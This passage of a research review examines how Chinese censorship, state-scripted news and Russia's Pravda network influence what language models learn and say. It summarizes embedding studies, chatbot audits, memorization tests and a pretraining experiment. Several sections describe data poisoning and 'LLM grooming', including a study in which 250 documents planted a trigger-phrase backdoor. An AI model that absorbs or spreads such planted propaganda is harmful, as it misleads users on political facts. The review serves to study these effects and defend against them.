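They used two pairs of word lists. The political pair has one list of words for stability and prosperity and another for chaos and decline, based on research on the themes of Party propaganda. The general pair comes from a Chinese dictionary of positive and negative expressions. They also ran the comparison with vectors from the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper. In the table, a negative number means the group's associations are less favorable than in Wikipedia, and an asterisk marks a p-value of 0.05 or less.

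| Group of words | Baidu Baike, political lists | Baidu Baike, general lists | *People's Daily*, political lists | *People's Daily*, general lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | −0.62* | 0.06 | −0.29 | −0.51* |
| Democracy | −0.50* | −0.56* | −0.40 | −0.97* |
| Elections | −0.27 | −0.33* | −0.43* | −0.91* |
| Collective action | −0.66* | −0.09 | −0.81* | −0.10 |
| Figures the Party denounces | −0.91* | 0.50 | 0.44 | −0.06 |
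| Social control | 0.70* | 0.68* | 0.82* | 0.58* |
| Communist Party | 1.05* | 1.39* | 1.39* | 1.22* |
| Figures the Party praises | 0.59* | 1.17* | 1.51* | 1.29* |

The result for democracy holds on both pairs of lists. For freedom and collective action, the encyclopedias differ clearly only on the political lists, so Baidu Baike associates both with instability but not with bad things in general. The largest and most consistent differences concern the Party and its leaders, and added praise explains these at least as well as removed criticism does.

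The figures the Party denounces, such as Liu Xiaobo and the Dalai Lama, are the most likely case of missing text. Their associations are strongly negative on one pair of word lists and, if anything, positive on the other. Yang and Roberts suspect that Baidu Baike has too little text about these people for their vectors to mean much. Two-thirds of 18 such figures had more pages linking to them on Chinese Wikipedia than on Baidu Baike, even though Chinese Wikipedia is much smaller.

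### From embeddings to a sentiment classifier

Yang and Roberts then tested whether these differences would affect a program that uses the vectors. They labeled about 5,000 general news headlines as positive, negative or neutral and trained classifiers on the positive and negative ones. They represented each headline as the average of its words' vectors, taken from one source or the other. They tested the classifiers on 12,628 Google News headlines containing the politically sensitive words.

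Overall accuracy was almost the same with either encyclopedia, but the errors differed. The most accurate classifier, a small neural network called TextCNN, labeled 82.8% of headlines correctly with Baidu Baike's vectors and 81.6% with Wikipedia's. With Baidu Baike's vectors, all three types of classifier rated headlines about freedom, democracy and collective action more negatively, and those about praised leaders more positively. For example, in one headline Taiwan's president Tsai Ing-wen hoped that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy as Taiwan does. Human readers had labeled it positive, and it was classified as positive with Wikipedia's vectors but negative with Baidu Baike's.

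The effect was weakest in TextCNN, the best classifier. When Yang and Roberts included neutral headlines, TextCNN no longer showed a clear difference for freedom, democracy or collective action, though it still did for the Party and its leaders. An embedding also gives a word the same vector in every sentence, while a large language model adjusts for context and was probably trained on both encyclopedias. These results show that the choice of Chinese training text can bias a program nobody designed to be political, but they can't be used to predict what a current model will answer.

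### The same prompts in two scripts

Mainland China writes Chinese in Simplified characters, while Taiwan and Hong Kong use Traditional ones. Ahmed and Knockel (2024), in *The Impact of Online Censorship on LLMs*, realized that this allows a comparison without translation, because a prompt can have the same words and grammar in both scripts. In their pilot, they found that Common Crawl contained pages from 325 of 326 websites known to follow Chinese censorship rules. The exception was Macao's government site. They also asked models a few sample questions, and the answers left out human rights abuses in Simplified Chinese but described them in Traditional.

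The full study, *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025), defines censorship bias as the result of training a model on "sanitized content", which is what remains after deletions, alterations and self-censorship. Such a model may be less likely to express prohibited views and more likely to express permitted ones. Censorship bias is narrower than the imprint because it excludes refusals that a regulator requires. Ahmed and colleagues tested only Western models to avoid mixing the bias with such refusals.

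Every prompt was "Tell me about" followed by a subject. The 1,147 sensitive subjects included 582 keywords from Chinese blocklists and the names of 500 political prisoners. The control subjects were 491 ordinary nouns. The team put each prompt to seven models ten times in each script between November 2024 and January 2025, so the results describe an earlier generation of models.

The team measured how often the models refused, and calculated how opinionated the answers were by adding the positive and negative scores from a sentiment program. They also computed vectors from the answers and checked how close the subjects' vectors were to those of 140 positive and negative adjectives.

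The fourth was CensorshipDetector, a classifier that the team built by training an existing multilingual model, XLM-RoBERTa, on 587,819 Baidu Baike articles labeled as censored and a copy of Chinese Wikipedia labeled as uncensored. It was 99.98% accurate on held-out articles. Most encyclopedia articles cover subjects that a censor would leave alone, so it must also have been recognizing something else, perhaps house style. In a harder test on news, it labeled 93% of 3,007 Chinese state media articles as censored and 87% of 2,032 articles from the Chinese edition of the *New York Times* as uncensored, for an overall accuracy of 91%. This shows that it can recognize official prose outside an encyclopedia, but not that it detects missing text, because state media and the *New York Times* differ in what they print as well as in what they leave out.

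### Results for seven models

Ahmed and colleagues report evidence of censorship bias in every model. The table compares their results for Chinese prompts with those for ordinary nouns. It shows whether the scripts differed significantly (p < 0.05) for sensitive subjects only, nouns only, both or neither.

| Model | Refusals | Opinion | CensorshipDetector | Adjectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | sensitive only | both | sensitive only | sensitive only |
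| GPT-4o mini | sensitive only | sensitive only | nouns only | neither |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | sensitive only | both | sensitive only | neither |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | sensitive only | neither | sensitive only | nouns only |
| Llama 3.2 | neither | neither | both | neither |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | sensitive only | sensitive only | neither | both |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | both | neither | neither | both |

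The 17 significant differences for sensitive subjects, compared with 8 for the control nouns, support the hypothesis, but less strongly than the claim about every model suggests. Llama 3.2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have no difference confined to sensitive subjects. The sensitive set is also more than twice as large as the control set, so a smaller difference can reach significance there. The tests also treat ten answers to the same prompt as ten independent observations, which makes the p-values too small.

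The refusals are hard to attribute to censorship. The models refused 9,835 times in Traditional Chinese and 7,850 times in Simplified, the reverse of what one might expect. Only GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro refused more often in Simplified. Ahmed and colleagues counted a significant difference in either direction as potential evidence of bias, but the refusals most often involved sexual subjects, so differences in safety training could easily explain the gap.

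The opinion scores fit better. Every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more opinionated in Traditional Chinese, though the difference was significant for only four. The same six models were more positive about pro-government subjects in Simplified and more positive about dissidents in Traditional. CensorshipDetector gave mixed results. For GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and both Gemini models, it classified more Simplified answers than Traditional ones as censored. For the two Claude models, it classified almost no Simplified answers as censored, but a substantial share of Traditional ones. That result is very strange if the classifier measures censorship. It may be responding to some other feature of how those models write in each script.

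The team also asked the questions in English and told the models to answer in one script or the other. Opinion still differed significantly in six models, which suggests that the language of the question is not the whole cause. On CensorshipDetector, the differences disappeared for Llama and the two Gemini models but appeared for GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that asking in English reduces the bias in most models, and that the languages of the question and the answer both matter. This is doubtful, because with English prompts the ordinary nouns used as controls produced 13 significant differences, nearly as many as the 15 for sensitive subjects.

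### Other differences between the scripts

A model can treat the two scripts differently even on non-political topics. In *Characterizing Bias*, Lyu, Kang and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models the definitions of 110 everyday things that have different names in mainland China and Taiwan. A computer mouse, for example, is *shu biao* on the mainland and *hua shu* in Taiwan. When the definition was in Traditional characters, the models repeatedly gave the mainland name for an average of 37.5 of the 110 things. They made the opposite mistake, giving a Taiwanese name in reply to Simplified characters, for an average of only 4.4. The terms they got wrong were scarce even in collections of Traditional Chinese text, so unequal amounts of training text probably explain much of this.

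These habits could distort the script comparison in either direction. Mainland wording in Traditional answers would make the two sets look more alike and hide some of the political difference. Taiwanese wording would make them look less alike, and CensorshipDetector might wrongly classify it as a lack of censorship. Ahmed and colleagues converted Traditional answers to Simplified characters before scoring them, but this doesn't replace Taiwanese words such as *hua shu*.

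The more basic problem is that Simplified Chinese text contains additions as well as gaps. Ahmed and colleagues print ChatGPT's answers to a few prompts. Asked about the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China, ChatGPT mentioned "some tense relations" with the Han majority in its Simplified answer but described camps and genocide in its Traditional one. Missing text could explain that difference. But when asked about the Communist Party in Simplified Chinese, ChatGPT also wrote that the Party's purpose is to seek happiness for the Chinese people, which closely follows a Party slogan. Missing text can't explain that, because the slogan must have come from text that someone published.

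Regional outlook is a third possible explanation. Even without censorship, many people in Taiwan would describe the Chinese government critically, and many on the mainland would describe it favorably. The control nouns don't rule this out, because people in both places are likely to write about furniture similarly. A control would need to use a subject that the two regions disagree on but the state has left alone, and such subjects are hard to find.

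Yang and Roberts acknowledge that they can't isolate censorship from the other differences between the encyclopedias. They regard Chinese Wikipedia as the closest available approximation to an uncensored Baidu Baike, but an imperfect one, because blocking Wikipedia on the mainland removed many of its potential editors and discouraged others abroad. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty in identifying the cause, though they say their controls favor a direct effect of online censorship. Both studies show that Chinese text from different political settings can lead to different outputs, but not how much of the difference comes from deletion.

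### An experiment on deletion alone

To isolate the effect of deletion, researchers would need a collection of posts saved before censors reached them, like the one King and colleagues built, with a record of which posts later disappeared. They could then take an open model trained on little Chinese text and train one copy on all the posts and another on only those that stayed online. A third copy, trained on the full collection minus a random selection of text as large as the deleted portion, would show how much of the difference between the first two came from having less training text.

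The questions should cover facts as well as favorability, and include events that nobody censored. Training another copy of the model on the surviving text plus state-scripted news would allow a direct comparison between removing text and adding it. Waight and colleagues' training experiment tests only the effect of adding text. None of this would capture self-censorship.

No one seems to have published this experiment with posts that Chinese censors deleted. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar design with uncensored facts. The team used OLMo 2, whose developers have released its training text and saved versions from many points in training. They picked simple facts, such as the capital of a country, that the model had learned during a particular short stretch of training. They replaced the documents from that stretch that mentioned both halves of the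 fact, such as "Paris" and "France", and repeated the training. Because even identical runs gave slightly different results, they ran each version five times.

Accuracy on those facts fell but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above what the model would have scored by always giving the most common answer. Accuracy on other facts barely changed. Some of the remaining knowledge may have come from earlier training, or from documents that connected the two names indirectly. Learning stopped completely only when the team replaced every document that mentioned either name, which made up 17% to 44% of the text in that stretch of training. If the same is true of political facts, censors who delete direct statements about an event but leave the names of the people and places will often fail to keep the event out of a model. A ban on the name itself, like WeChat's on Liu Xiaobo, would be much more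 effective if it covered the public web.

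## What state-written text does to a model

Added text is easier to study than missing text because researchers have copies of it. They can look for it in a training collection, test whether a model has memorized it, and train a model on more of it. Waight and colleagues did all of this with Chinese state-coordinated media in the first three of their six studies. A Russian network of websites is a different case because it may exist mainly to influence chatbots. Researchers disagree about whether it works.

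### Official text in an open collection

Study 1 compares the 189,486,611 documents in the Chinese part of CulturaX with two sets of state-coordinated media. The sets contain 423,134 scripted newspaper articles and 198,693 articles from the Xuexi Qiangguo app, with duplicates removed.

Web pages seldom copy an article exactly, because they also contain menus, advertisements and other stories. The team therefore broke every document into all its sequences of five consecutive words and measured the overlap by cosine similarity. If no sequence repeats within a document, the formula is

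$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{n_{ab}}{\sqrt{n_a\,n_b}}$$

where *n*ₐ and *n*ᵦ are the numbers of sequences in the two documents and *n*ₐᵦ is the number they share. An article and a web page with 100 sequences each would score 0.2 if they shared 20. If the page were four times as long, they would have to share 40.

The team counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match. To check this cut-off, two research assistants read a sample of pairs and judged whether one text was copied from the other or both were copied from a third. Even among pairs just above the cut-off, with scores between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant found copying in 85.6% and the other in 94.8%.

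The search matched 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total. The rate was much higher among documents containing keywords for Chinese leaders and institutions, ranging from 3.28% to 23.98% depending on the keyword, while documents about soccer and the weather were close to the overall rate. Some of these searches favored official prose. The one for plenums of the Party's Central Committee, for example, counted only pages that contained "Communist Party", "Central Committee" and "plenum", and independent writers probably use all three together less often. But a model would also have to learn about plenums from those pages, so the high rate still matters.

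Waight and colleagues searched CulturaX for the text of 745,640 Wikipedia articles, using the same method as for state-coordinated media. The Wikipedia text matched 0.13% of documents, about a twelfth of the rate for state-coordinated media. The researchers also point out that documents matching state-coordinated media are 41 times as numerous as pages from Chinese Wikipedia. This exaggerates the difference, because it counts copies of official text anywhere on the web but only Wikipedia's own pages.

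A matched page may have only one official paragraph. The research assistants most often labeled pairs as having no central focus, usually because the web page combined unrelated items. The state-coordinated share of the words in CulturaX could therefore be well below 1.64%. But the method misses paraphrased official text, and the two sets of articles are a small part of what the state publishes. When the team matched a sample of CulturaX against 7.2 million Xinhua articles and 89,793 transcripts of state television's evening news, the match rates were higher, even for soccer and the weather.

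Only 12.2% of the matched documents came from a known government or news website, compared with 7.64% of all the Chinese documents. A developer who blocked all those sites would still keep almost nine-tenths of the matches. The team's list of 3,383 mainland news sites is probably incomplete, but the matches are scattered across many kinds of site. The ten sites with the most matches include Xinhua and a site owned by the Party's Beijing committee, but also the sites of a biotech company and a machinery maker, and a site for reading novels. Together they account for fewer than 22,000 of the 3.1 million matches. Waight and colleagues think that some matches come from sites that have to carry the scripts, and that more come from standard official phrasing spreading across the Chinese internet.

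### Phrases that commercial models complete

CulturaX is public, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not disclose their training text. Study 2 therefore tests whether their models can complete official phrases from memory. Models memorize only a small part of their training text, and they are more likely to memorize text that appears often. The team looked for phrases that were both common in state-coordinated media and distinctive of it.

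They used phrases of 20 words, about as long as a typical sentence in the scripted articles. To choose them, they ran a lasso regression to predict whether a document was state-coordinated. Lasso gives most candidate phrases a weight of zero, leaving only the most informative. They kept the 1,000 phrases that best predicted state-coordinated media and, for comparison, the 1,000 that best predicted other Chinese documents in CulturaX.

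The team gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and had it generate the most probable continuation. They then calculated the edit distance, the number of characters one would have to add, delete or replace to turn the model's ending into the real one, and divided it by the length of the longer ending. They counted a phrase as memorized if the result was below 0.4. This threshold allows for some real differences. In an official phrase about countries that want to develop faster while keeping their independence, a model replaced "independence" with "unique culture", and the phrase still counted as memorized. Other endings matched exactly, including a string of slogans about Xi Jinping Thought, the "Four Confidences" and the "Two Upholds".

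Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, completed between 3% and almost 10% of the official phrases. These rates were at least as high as those for the ordinary web phrases. With a stricter cut-off of 0.2, they fell by about half.

A model can complete some phrases without having memorized a particular document, just as anyone who knows English can finish "ladies and". If official phrases were simply more predictable, the result would mean little. To check, the team collected all the endings that followed each ten-word opening *X* in 5% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, and calculated Shannon's entropy:

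$$H(X) = -\sum_{i} p(x_i)\log p(x_i)$$

Here *p*(*x*ᵢ) is the proportion of cases with ending *x*ᵢ. The entropy is zero if an opening always has the same ending and increases as the endings become more varied. The median entropy was 0.836 for official phrases and 0.002 for web phrases, so the official phrases were harder to predict.

The web openings were also much more common, with a median of 3,469 appearances in the sample compared with 89 for the official ones. Because the web phrases were both more frequent and more predictable, one would expect models to complete them more often. But many of them are legal boilerplate, such as notices that a site doesn't endorse the articles it reprints. If developers filter out such notices before training, the web phrases are too easy a benchmark for the official ones to beat. Even so, the models' ability to complete the official phrases shows that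 they were trained on a good deal of official language.

The models may have read the scripted articles themselves or only pages that repeat the slogans. To find out, the team took 6,499 articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day, picked three consecutive sentences at random from each, and gave the models the first half of each passage. The models produced 50 near-copies of 37 passages, and 26 of the 50 came from Claude 3 Opus. The most convincing example is from a report on an interest rate cut in May 2015. Given only an opening that announced the cut, three models supplied the new lending rate of 5.1% and deposit rate of 2.25% in nearly the original words.

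Other cases are weaker evidence. In a report on the launch of the Tianzhou-1 cargo spacecraft, the opening used as the prompt included a photo caption with the same sentences as the ending, so the models could have copied them. Several more are messages of condolence, which follow a fixed formula. The better examples are enough to show that commercial models were trained on some scripted articles, but 37 passages out of 6,499 are little basis for estimating how many.

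These tests date from January 2025. Waight and colleagues have since repeated the phrase test on current models for the paper's companion website. The newer models complete the phrases substantially more often, and still complete official phrases at least as often as ordinary web phrases. Larger models memorize more of everything, so the increase is probably due to their size and doesn't show that developers have added more official text.

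### Training a model on scripts

A model could memorize slogans without its opinions changing. In study 3, Waight and colleagues therefore gave Llama 2 13b, an open model with 13 billion weights and very little Chinese in its original training, additional pretraining on three kinds of Chinese text:

- scripted news articles
- unscripted articles from the same set of 46 newspapers, which are also under state control
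- random web documents from CulturaX, excluding any that scored above 0.1 for similarity to state-coordinated media

To match the two sets of news articles, the team used a topic model, a program that estimates how much of each document concerns each of 110 topics. They grouped similar topics and paired each scripted article with an unscripted one on the same broad subject, from the same year and of similar length. They dropped the scripted articles that had no counterpart, about 13%, which left 41,517 articles of each kind. They matched the web documents on length only.

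The team trained a separate copy of the model on each kind of text, saving a version after every 6,400 examples up to 64,000. Each example was at most 512 tokens long, so 64,000 examples contain at most 33 million tokens, less than a six-thousandth of the Chinese text in CulturaX. To save computing power, the team used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. They then taught every version to answer questions, using the same 6,706 instructions and answers, most of them in English.

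Finally, they asked each version 144 questions in Chinese about China. They put the same questions to the original model, which had received the same instruction training. GPT-4o compared each version's answers with the original's and chose the one more favorable to China for each question. A version's win rate is the share of these comparisons it won. A rate of 50% would mean that the additional text had made no difference.

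After only 6,400 examples of scripted news, the win rate was almost 80%. It also rose above 50% with unscripted news and random web text, but by less. The win rate measures how often an answer is more favorable, not by how much, so the team also had GPT-4o judge each answer separately. Scripted news again had the largest effect. The table summarizes two translated Chinese answers from each version after 64,000 examples.

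| Additional text | Is China an autocracy? | Are Chinese local elections fair and just? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes, power is concentrated in the central government | To a certain extent |
| Random web text | Yes, and the Communist Party leads the government | Yes, under a "multi-party system" |
| Unscripted news | No, it is a socialist state with a hybrid system | Yes, but many rules are unfair and candidates need government approval |
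| Scripted news | No, its socialist system is a form of democracy | Yes, and the government severely punishes misconduct |

Individual answers are erratic. On a question about elections, for example, the version trained on random web text was less critical than the one trained on state-controlled news, and it was wrong about the party system. The win rates are better evidence because they cover 144 questions.

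### What the comparison rules out

The results for random web text suggest that Chinese text in general makes a model more favorable to China, perhaps because many people who write in Chinese are fond of the country. That can't be the whole explanation, because the three kinds of text had different effects. News style and a general focus on politics can't alone explain the effect of scripted news either, since the unscripted articles had both, so something more specific to the scripts made a difference.

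Slant alone may not explain the scripts' effect. The topic groups were broad, and one was just local politics, so the scripts could have mentioned national leaders more often than the unscripted articles they were paired with. Scripts are also repetitive. The 6,499 widely printed articles in the phrase test came from the same set and included only 1,788 distinct texts. A model learns a claim more thoroughly when it is trained on several near-identical articles that contain it. Repetition is part of how a state coordinates the news, so it belongs in the measured effect, but the experiment can't separate its effect from that of wording.

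The difference between scripted and unscripted news also leaves out much of the state's influence, because editors of unscripted articles still work under censorship and the random web text comes from a censored internet.

### Spread to other languages

The team also asked the 144 questions in other languages, using the versions trained on scripted news. The effect was strongest in Simplified Chinese, the script of the training articles. It was next strongest in Traditional Chinese and Japanese, smaller in Korean, and generally weaker in Russian, Spanish and Vietnamese. English answers also became more favorable, but less so than Chinese ones.

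Waight and colleagues attribute this pattern to shared tokens. The word for "government", 政府, is written the same way in Simplified Chinese, Traditional Chinese and Japanese. Training on Chinese articles changes how the model handles those characters, which it also uses when it answers in Japanese. Korean shares fewer tokens with Chinese.

Shared culture or vocabulary could instead explain the effect, since Japan and Korea have both borrowed heavily from China. Vietnamese has also borrowed many Chinese words but uses the Latin alphabet. The effect is weaker in Vietnamese, which suggests that the written form matters more. Six languages are too few to be sure, especially as Llama 2 was trained on different amounts of each.

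If commercial models behave similarly, text that Beijing writes for mainland readers could influence the answers people get in Taiwan and Japan. It would have less influence on opinions about other subjects, since answers in the experiment about the other five countries in the question set, including Russia and the United States, changed much less than answers about China.

### How commercial training differs

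Waight and colleagues say the experiment shows a plausible mechanism, but that they do not know how closely it resembles commercial training. Several differences between the two probably make the experiment's effect larger than the effect in commercial models.

The most important difference from commercial training is the order of the data. Models tend to lose some of what they learned early in training as later examples change the same weights, which is called catastrophic forgetting. The experiment added the scripted news last, just before a short round of instruction training, while a commercial developer would normally mix it in with everything else. The experiment also used undiluted scripts, whereas only 1.64% of Chinese documents in CulturaX matched state-coordinated media. And because Llama 2 had been trained on so little Chinese, it had little earlier learning in the language to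 offset the effect of the new articles.

Commercial models also go through much more post-training. When the team translated the instructions into Chinese, the effect of the scripted news shrank. Developers who do a lot of post-training in Chinese may therefore weaken the influence of official text, though the experiment can't show by how much.

Other differences could make the real effect larger. A commercial model may be trained on the same official phrase thousands of times, and it has far more capacity to memorize it than a model with 13 billion weights. The team repeated the Llama 2 experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model, and reached the same conclusions, including that the effect spreads to other languages. Using a smaller set of additional weights made little difference.

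The experiment is therefore good evidence of the effect's direction but poor evidence of its size, so the 80% win rate is not a sound estimate for any commercial model.

### The Pravda network

China's newspapers print scripts to influence their readers, and any effect on language models is probably accidental. But a government could also publish text specifically to influence models, which is often called LLM grooming. The usual example is Russia's Pravda network, which published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Its roughly 150 websites mostly republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

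These sites attract few human readers; one had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who produces propaganda in Moscow, had told Russian officials that by promoting Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

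*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reports that NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories spread by the Pravda network. According to Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives*, the chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.55% of their answers and gave no real answer in 18.22%. NewsGuard did not publish results for individual chatbots.

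In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) criticized this audit for not publishing its full list of questions or its scoring rules. They also objected that it used obscure questions designed to get past safety filters and counted answers that mentioned a claim but flagged it as disinformation. They proposed data voids as a different explanation. These are subjects on which reputable sources have published very little. A chatbot that searches for such a subject finds mostly unreliable pages, whether or not anyone was trying to influence it.

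In their own audit, Alyukov and colleagues put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, asking each question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Five of the questions came from NewsGuard. Three were about well-known claims, such as the claim that NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine. The other five were about claims found only in Pravda stories, such as the claim that the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia.

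Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. None of those 34 answers were about the well-known claims. Copilot produced 28 of them and Grok produced six. Only four used a Pravda link to support a false claim, but most of the other 30 were also poor. About a third of the 30 presented the sites as one side of "conflicting reports", and only one explicitly identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation.

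The sample is smaller than it seems, because the 416 answers come from only 13 questions and the chatbots usually gave the same answer each time. Still, the audit suggests that NewsGuard's 33% figure is a poor guide to what ordinary users see. In April 2025, these chatbots were unlikely to give a Pravda story to someone who asked about NATO in Ukraine.

The audit is less convincing as a test of grooming. Alyukov and colleagues reason that successful grooming would lead chatbots to cite Pravda sites on all kinds of questions. But so many other pages discuss NATO's role in Ukraine that even a very capable propagandist would struggle to displace them, so both explanations predict that Pravda will succeed mainly on obscure subjects. Both can also be true, since the data-void explanation is about where propaganda reaches an answer and grooming is about why someone published it.

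Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target data voids but doubt that this one does, because the network translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered the subject. Maristany de las Casas (2025), however, notes in *Talking points* that earlier research found signs of hostile states trying to exploit data voids to influence chatbots. An article in Lawfare attributes some failures to false stories that have spread widely across the web and others to direct attempts to corrupt AI systems. A network that publishes millions of articles will fill some data voids even if it doesn't target them.

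### Live search and training data

Neither audit shows that Russian propaganda has changed a model's weights. Many chatbots can search the web while answering. The search system fetches several pages and adds their text to the user's question, and the model then writes an answer based on both. Its weights stay the same, so answers that come from live search are not part of the imprint. When an answer links to a Pravda article, the claim probably came from a search, and the company could prevent this by blocking the site. Sadeghi and Blachez also describe the network as infiltrating "retrieved data".

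If a model learned the same claim in training, blocking the site would not remove it. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), looks for evidence of this. DFRLab found that Common Crawl had 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The increase is very fast, though a single monthly crawl has around two billion pages. CulturaX is a much smaller collection, but its Chinese documents that match state-coordinated media outnumber those 40,000 articles by more than 75 to 1.

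A page in Common Crawl may also never reach a model's training data, because developers filter the archive. DFRLab therefore tested whether Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model with no post-training, could continue a known article from its opening sentence. The model reproduced almost word for word a January 2023 article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, claiming that the United States had biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year.

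The results for other campaigns were mixed. Common Crawl had nearly 10,000 archived pages from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, but the model could not reproduce any of the text DFRLab tried. DFRLab also tested Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that republish state media under other names. Most of the firms' pages load their text with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's software doesn't run, so the archive had saved empty pages. The exceptions were paid press releases, and the model could reproduce one from a Chinese state broadcaster about its documentary on the Iraq War.

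DFRLab could not properly test the Pravda network, because most of its articles appeared after the model's training data ended in December 2023. DFRLab's statement that training data "has already been compromised" is therefore fair for RT but premature for Pravda. Models can also learn from many pages that they cannot recite, so DFRLab cannot conclude that Doppelgänger pages were absent from the training data just because the model failed to recite them.

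DFRLab also cites an October 2025 experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, which found that 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise a model. Those documents taught models to react to a rare trigger phrase, and almost no other training text would have contradicted them. Changing how a model describes the war in Ukraine is much harder, because its training data includes a vast number of other pages about the war.

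Propaganda could also enter the training data indirectly. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), a study with the Finnish company CheckFirst, found Pravda sites cited in Wikipedia articles and in the notes that X users add to misleading posts. A developer who blocked the network's sites might still train on a Wikipedia sentence that relied on one of them. Similarly, blocking official Chinese sites would leave most of the matching pages in the data.

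Waight and colleagues expect an institution's influence to depend on which language it publishes in, how much text it publishes, and how consistently it phrases its main ideas. Chinese scripts are plentiful and consistently worded. Pravda's English articles are at a disadvantage because they compete with more text than exists in any other language. DFRLab expects the network to have more influence in other languages, where models have less text to learn from. With an open model trained on more recent data, researchers could test this by giving it the openings of Pravda articles in several languages and comparing how many it can complete in each.

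## How to compare a model's answers across languages

Most audits of political slant use paired prompts, in which a researcher asks the same model the same question in two languages and compares the answers. Using one model avoids many of the problems of comparing a Chinese company's model with an American one. But this method only measures the gap between languages. That gap will understate the imprint if official text has also made the English answers more favorable, as the Llama 2 experiment suggests it can, and may overstate it if the answers differ for reasons unrelated to any state.

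### Four kinds of difference

A model's responses in two languages can differ in the facts they state, how much detail they give, how favorable they are to a government, and whether they answer the question at all. The example responses below are invented and concern a bridge collapse that killed 40 people.

| What differs | Answer in one language | Answer in the other |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | The collapse killed 40 people. | The collapse killed 12 people. |
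| Detail | The collapse killed 40 people, two years after engineers warned the ministry. | The collapse killed 40 people. |
| Favorability | The ministry took three whole days to clear the wreckage. | The ministry cleared the wreckage in just three days. |
| Willingness | The collapse killed 40 people. | I can't discuss this subject. |

One kind of difference can occur without the others. The answer that omits the engineers' warning contains no false statement and no praise, but it makes the ministry look better. The two answers about the wreckage give the same fact in equal detail. If the answers in both languages gave the death toll as 12, they would match but both be wrong. A refusal can't be scored for favorability because it doesn't describe the ministry.

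Each kind therefore needs its own measure. For facts, researchers check whether the answers agree. For detail, they need a list of points that a full answer should include. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) measured soft censorship in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* by counting omissions of points that most models mention. For favorability, a judge, usually a person or another model, reads both answers and picks the one that is kinder to the government. The favorability gap is how much more often the judge picks the answer in one language than the answer in the other.

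Refusals are easier to define, but a program can still miscount them. Noels and colleagues separated error messages, stock phrases repeated across questions, and refusals the model writes anew. To find the last kind, they gave a second model each answer and the subject's Wikipedia page, and asked whether the answer matched the page, contradicted it or was a refusal. Of 156,486 answers about political figures, 3.3% were refusals and 8.8% were invented descriptions (hallucinations). Counting both as refusals would have more than tripled the refusal rate.

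### Comparing facts with RankC

Cross-lingual consistency is the degree to which a model gives the same answer in different languages, whether or not it is right. Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, proposed a measure called RankC, which compares a model's whole ranking of possible answers. For each question they took a list of candidates, such as Apple, Google and Nintendo for Steve Jobs's employer, and translated it into every language. The model's probabilities then ranked the candidates separately in each language. For languages *l* and *l′*,

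$$\text{RankC}(l,l')=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{i=1}^{|Q|}\sum_{j=1}^{N_i}w_j\,P@j,\qquad w_j=\frac{e^{-j}}{e^{-1}+e^{-2}+\dots+e^{-N_i}}$$

Here |*Q*| is the number of questions and *N*ᵢ is the number of candidates for question *i*. *P@j* is the proportion of the top *j* candidates that the two languages have in common, and the weights *w*ⱼ make the highest ranks count most.

Qi and colleagues illustrate this with the original language of the film *The Godfather*. In English the model ranks the candidates Italian, English, Russian, and in Spanish it ranks them Italian, Russian, English. The first choices match, so *P@1* is 1. The top two have only Italian in common, so *P@2* is 1/2. The top three are the same set, so *P@3* is 1. The weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the score is

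$$0.67\times1+0.24\times\tfrac12+0.09\times1=0.88$$

This score is high even though the model is wrong in both languages, since the film is in English. If the Spanish ranking had been Russian, Italian, English, the score would have been only 0.21.

Most questions had about ten candidate answers, so two languages that always rank the same answer first would score at least 63%, while two random rankings would average about 16%. The three main models tested averaged between 25% and 32%, which is poor.

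The best predictor of consistency was shared vocabulary, which Qi and colleagues measured as the number of tokens two languages have in common divided by the number that appear in either. Across 53 languages, its correlation with RankC was between 0.61 and 0.74, depending on the model and the text used to measure vocabulary. The correlation was at most 0.40 for how closely related the languages are and at most 0.22 for grammatical similarity. A model could give different answers even in closely related languages when the two versions of a question shared few tokens. For example, one model answered London in Russian and Moscow in Ukrainian when asked where David Cameron worked.

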